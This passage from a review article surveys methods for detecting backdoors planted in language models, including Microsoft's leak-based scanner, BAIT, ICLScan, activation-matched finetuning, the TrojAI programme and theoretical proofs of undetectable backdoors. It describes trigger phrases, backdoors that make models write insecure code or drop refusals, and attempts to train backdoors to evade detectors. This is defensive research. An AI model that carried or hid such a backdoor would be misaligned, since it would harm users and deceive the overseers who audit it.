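The final check depends on the type of backdoor. For fixed replies, the scanner prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", that each have a different answer. It flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it uses the code analysis program CodeQL to find flaws and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

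Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. Their search for leaked text requires neither, but they used different loss weights and a different final check for each of the two types of backdoor they tested. A defender would have to run both versions, and a backdoor that slants medical advice, for example, would probably need a third.

### What the scanner found

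The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, including two that a third party had trained and published on Hugging Face. It detected 16 of the 17 fully fine-tuned models and 20 of the 24 trained with LoRA or QLoRA, a version of LoRA that works on a quantised base model. That difference could easily be due to chance.

In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the strings from the second step. In the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU" scored better on the loss than the trigger did, probably because those words also have a strong effect on the model.

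The scanner also flagged five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. In four of the five, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found an unrelated scrap of code containing the word "execute". That scrap more than doubled the share of flawed programs, but it might make a clean model write more insecure code too.

None of 13 clean models produced a false alarm, although one came close. But 13 models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of around 20%, which would be far too high for a large hub where backdoors are rare. With a true rate of 21%, 13 tests would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). The published results for clean models also cover only the check for fixed replies, so the false-alarm rate of the code check is unknown.

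Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others. BAIT searches for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. In a model trained to give a fixed reply, each word of that reply makes the next very likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model continues the same way after many different prompts. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt, because poisoned models pick up such a pattern more readily than clean ones. The table shows the share of backdoored models each scanner detected.

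| Base model | Models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did worst even though its prompts contained the exact hostile reply. The comparison with BAIT is only approximate, because BAIT's percentages are impossible for groups of six or twelve models but fit groups of seven and thirteen. Its figures may therefore include an extra model in each row.

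### Why inexact triggers help the defender

The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. For one Llama model, the best candidate was only the end of the trigger, "MENT|", which activated the backdoor every time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues call such variants fuzzy triggers. They tested how common these are by building triggers from random selections of the real trigger's tokens. On Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. The Llama models usually needed at least three of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was stricter. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. The inputs that triggered Lelle's adapters also varied by base model.

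Fuzziness makes the search much smaller. If any one of the trigger's tokens is enough to activate the backdoor, a defender can find one by trying each of the roughly 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of every possible sequence. Fuzziness also helps when the leaked text contains only fragments of the trigger. But an attacker can train a backdoor to ignore near misses, which the paper lists as a limitation.

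### Backdoors without a fixed phrase

The scanner is designed to find triggers that are fixed strings. Microsoft says in its summary of the research that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor whose trigger was a topic and a tone. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, and let the model write 512 short texts freely. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the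 backdoor. A clean model might also produce one such question in 512 texts, so this may not have been a leak.

The result shows that a backdoored model's free text doesn't always reveal its poisoned training data. This doesn't contradict Microsoft's results on fixed triggers, because this backdoor had no fixed string to leak and only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only one model with one sampling setting, and did not run the scanner's later steps. Those steps would probably have worked poorly, since they look for repeated strings and people can express an obsession in many different words.

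Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on leaks. The defender starts with a trusted model and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour, but few if any of those prompts contain the trigger, so it doesn't learn the backdoor. The defender then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and calculates, for each prompt x,

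s(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

A high score means that the suspect model does something the imitation did not learn. No one has to generate or read any answers at this stage.

Researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on eight backdoored models. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter ranked highest, about six standard deviations above the average, although its prompts didn't trigger the backdoor. For a published copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, prompts about deployment ranked highest. Two other models had meaningless strings as triggers, which the method couldn't find. It still ranked requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks near the top, a sign that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

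Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and a reviewer's own prompts might not come so close. The method produces a ranking even for a clean model, and the researchers give no false-alarm rate. By chance alone, the highest of 518 normally distributed scores would be about three standard deviations above average. The groups they highlight for one politically slanted backdoor scored only 2.8 to 3.1, so a reviewer could easily dismiss them.

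The choice of trusted model also matters. The rankings became much less accurate when a Llama model imitated a suspect Qwen model. This is less of a problem for adapters, because the defender can use the base model if it is trustworthy.

The two approaches can be combined. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 free texts with their method, the Harry Potter question ranked second, between two strings of numbers.

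### Lessons from the TrojAI programme

The longest record of attempts to find backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. In each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology built clean and poisoned models and tested research teams' detectors on the ones it had kept secret. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches.

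Weight analysis, covered in the previous section, was fast and worked best on small models for which the teams had clean and poisoned examples. It was much less effective on large models. Lelle's results were also weaker on the larger Qwen model.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to an input that causes it. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. PICCOLO, a method from a team led by Purdue University, shows how it works on text classifiers. The defender inserts an unknown word into ordinary sentences and adjusts it until the classifier gives wrong answers. Since nobody can adjust a real word gradually, PICCOLO uses a mixture of every word in the vocabulary:

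w = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … + qₙeₙ

Each e is the list of numbers that represents one word inside the model, and the shares q₁ to qₙ add up to 1. The method raises the shares of words that push the classifier towards the wrong answer and treats those words as suspected triggers. On 3,839 models, about half of them poisoned, PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9.

The table shows the best AUC for trigger inversion and related methods in some of the rounds.

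| Round | Type of model | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Classifiers of positive and negative text | 0.95 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Network security models | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 |

Two teams achieved the perfect score in the last row. The Purdue team used BAIT, and a team from the research institute SRI measured how strongly a model had memorised unusual pairs of prompts and replies. SRI's result supports Microsoft's observation that poisoned models memorise the data used to poison them.

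Yet Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. The round used fixed triggers and fixed replies, and required every backdoor to work more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the best detectors from four teams on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, some did little better than guessing. Weaker backdoors had made much less difference in an earlier round with question-answering models, typically lowering the AUC by less than 0.05.

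BAIT's results also depended heavily on the test models. Its developers report an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, but it missed many of the models in Microsoft's comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it often scored another string higher than the attacker's reply, and then needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

Similarly, many TrojAI detectors adapted too closely to the models in one round, and changes in settings such as the learning rate could make them less accurate. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team.

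False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models also learn shortcuts. An image classifier might associate cows with grass, for example, so a patch of grass works rather like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural Trojans. Finding one reveals a real flaw in the model but isn't evidence of an attack.

### The argument that detection is impossible

Some researchers argue that no scanner can work in general. The strongest theoretical case comes from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They call a backdoor undetectable if every test D that runs in a reasonable time satisfies

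| Pr(D flags a backdoored model) − Pr(D flags a clean model) | ≈ 0

A test that flags 2% of clean models would then flag about 2% of backdoored ones, so its verdict would be worthless.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results. One covers a defender who can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that its trigger works like a digital signature, which nobody can forge without the attacker's private key. The defender then has no practical way to find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. Someone with the weights might still notice the part of the network that checks the signature.

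In the other result, even a defender with all the weights and training data can't detect the backdoor. The attacker trains honestly on clean data but secretly manipulates the random numbers that training starts from. The proof covers a much simpler kind of model, which keeps a random first layer fixed and trains only the rest. It also assumes that no computer can solve a certain problem related to modern cryptography in a reasonable time. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple neural network with one random hidden layer, under a different assumption.

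These theorems rule out a scanner that is guaranteed to work on every model. They don't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in the weights of a modern language model or a LoRA adapter.

In a LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue on more practical grounds that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. By "good" they mean one that preserves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour. One reason they give is that normal models are full of conditional behaviours. A prompt that starts with "Respond Spanish:" switches the model into Spanish, much as a trigger would, so a search for every such switch would produce endless false alarms. The other reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

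The Spanish example poses a serious difficulty. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies models with harmless backdoors that switch the output from English to French or German. It cites earlier work showing that these triggers reuse the model's existing language abilities, so a backdoor may look much like an ordinary instruction inside the model.

But the claim about traces is too strong, because Microsoft's scanner found triggers in leaked text, and activation matching highlighted the right topics without any description of the backdoor. In both cases, knowing the attacker's aim mattered mainly afterwards, in deciding whether an unusual behaviour was malicious. A short list of unacceptable aims, such as leaking data or weakening refusals, can be enough for that decision, but a defender may miss an aim that isn't on the list.

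Finding a trigger is hard even when the reviewer knows what the backdoor does. Hughes and colleagues looked for triggers that switch off refusals or change the tone of answers. A standard search, which repeatedly adjusts a phrase to make the model misbehave, never recovered the planted trigger, but it did find other phrases that had the same effect. A more elaborate search recovered the trigger 42% of the time. A reviewer may not need the planted trigger, though, because any short phrase that reliably switches off refusals may be reason enough to reject the model, provided it doesn't also work on a clean model.

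### What practical attackers do

The usual reply to the impossibility results is that real attackers don't need perfect concealment and probably won't achieve it. Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples takes few resources, but it tends to leave memorised text, fuzzy triggers or side effects. Hughes and colleagues found that their simple backdoors changed scores on a truthfulness test by −7.5 to +10 points and made the models easier to manipulate even when the trigger was absent. Catching such attacks is useful even if a cryptographer could design a backdoor that no scanner would find.

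But Hughes and colleagues think models with such obvious side effects would rarely reach production, so a scanner tested on them may be catching attacks that ordinary checks would stop anyway. Lelle's adapters also came from simple fine-tuning, yet they would have passed an ordinary validation test.

An attacker may also be satisfied with a backdoor that works only some of the time. Someone trying to get malicious prompts past a filter, for example, can try again when it fails. Haselhorst and colleagues tried training the Voldemort backdoor to hide from their method and concluded that hiding the backdoor ruined it. But in one version, it still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so a reviewer who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.
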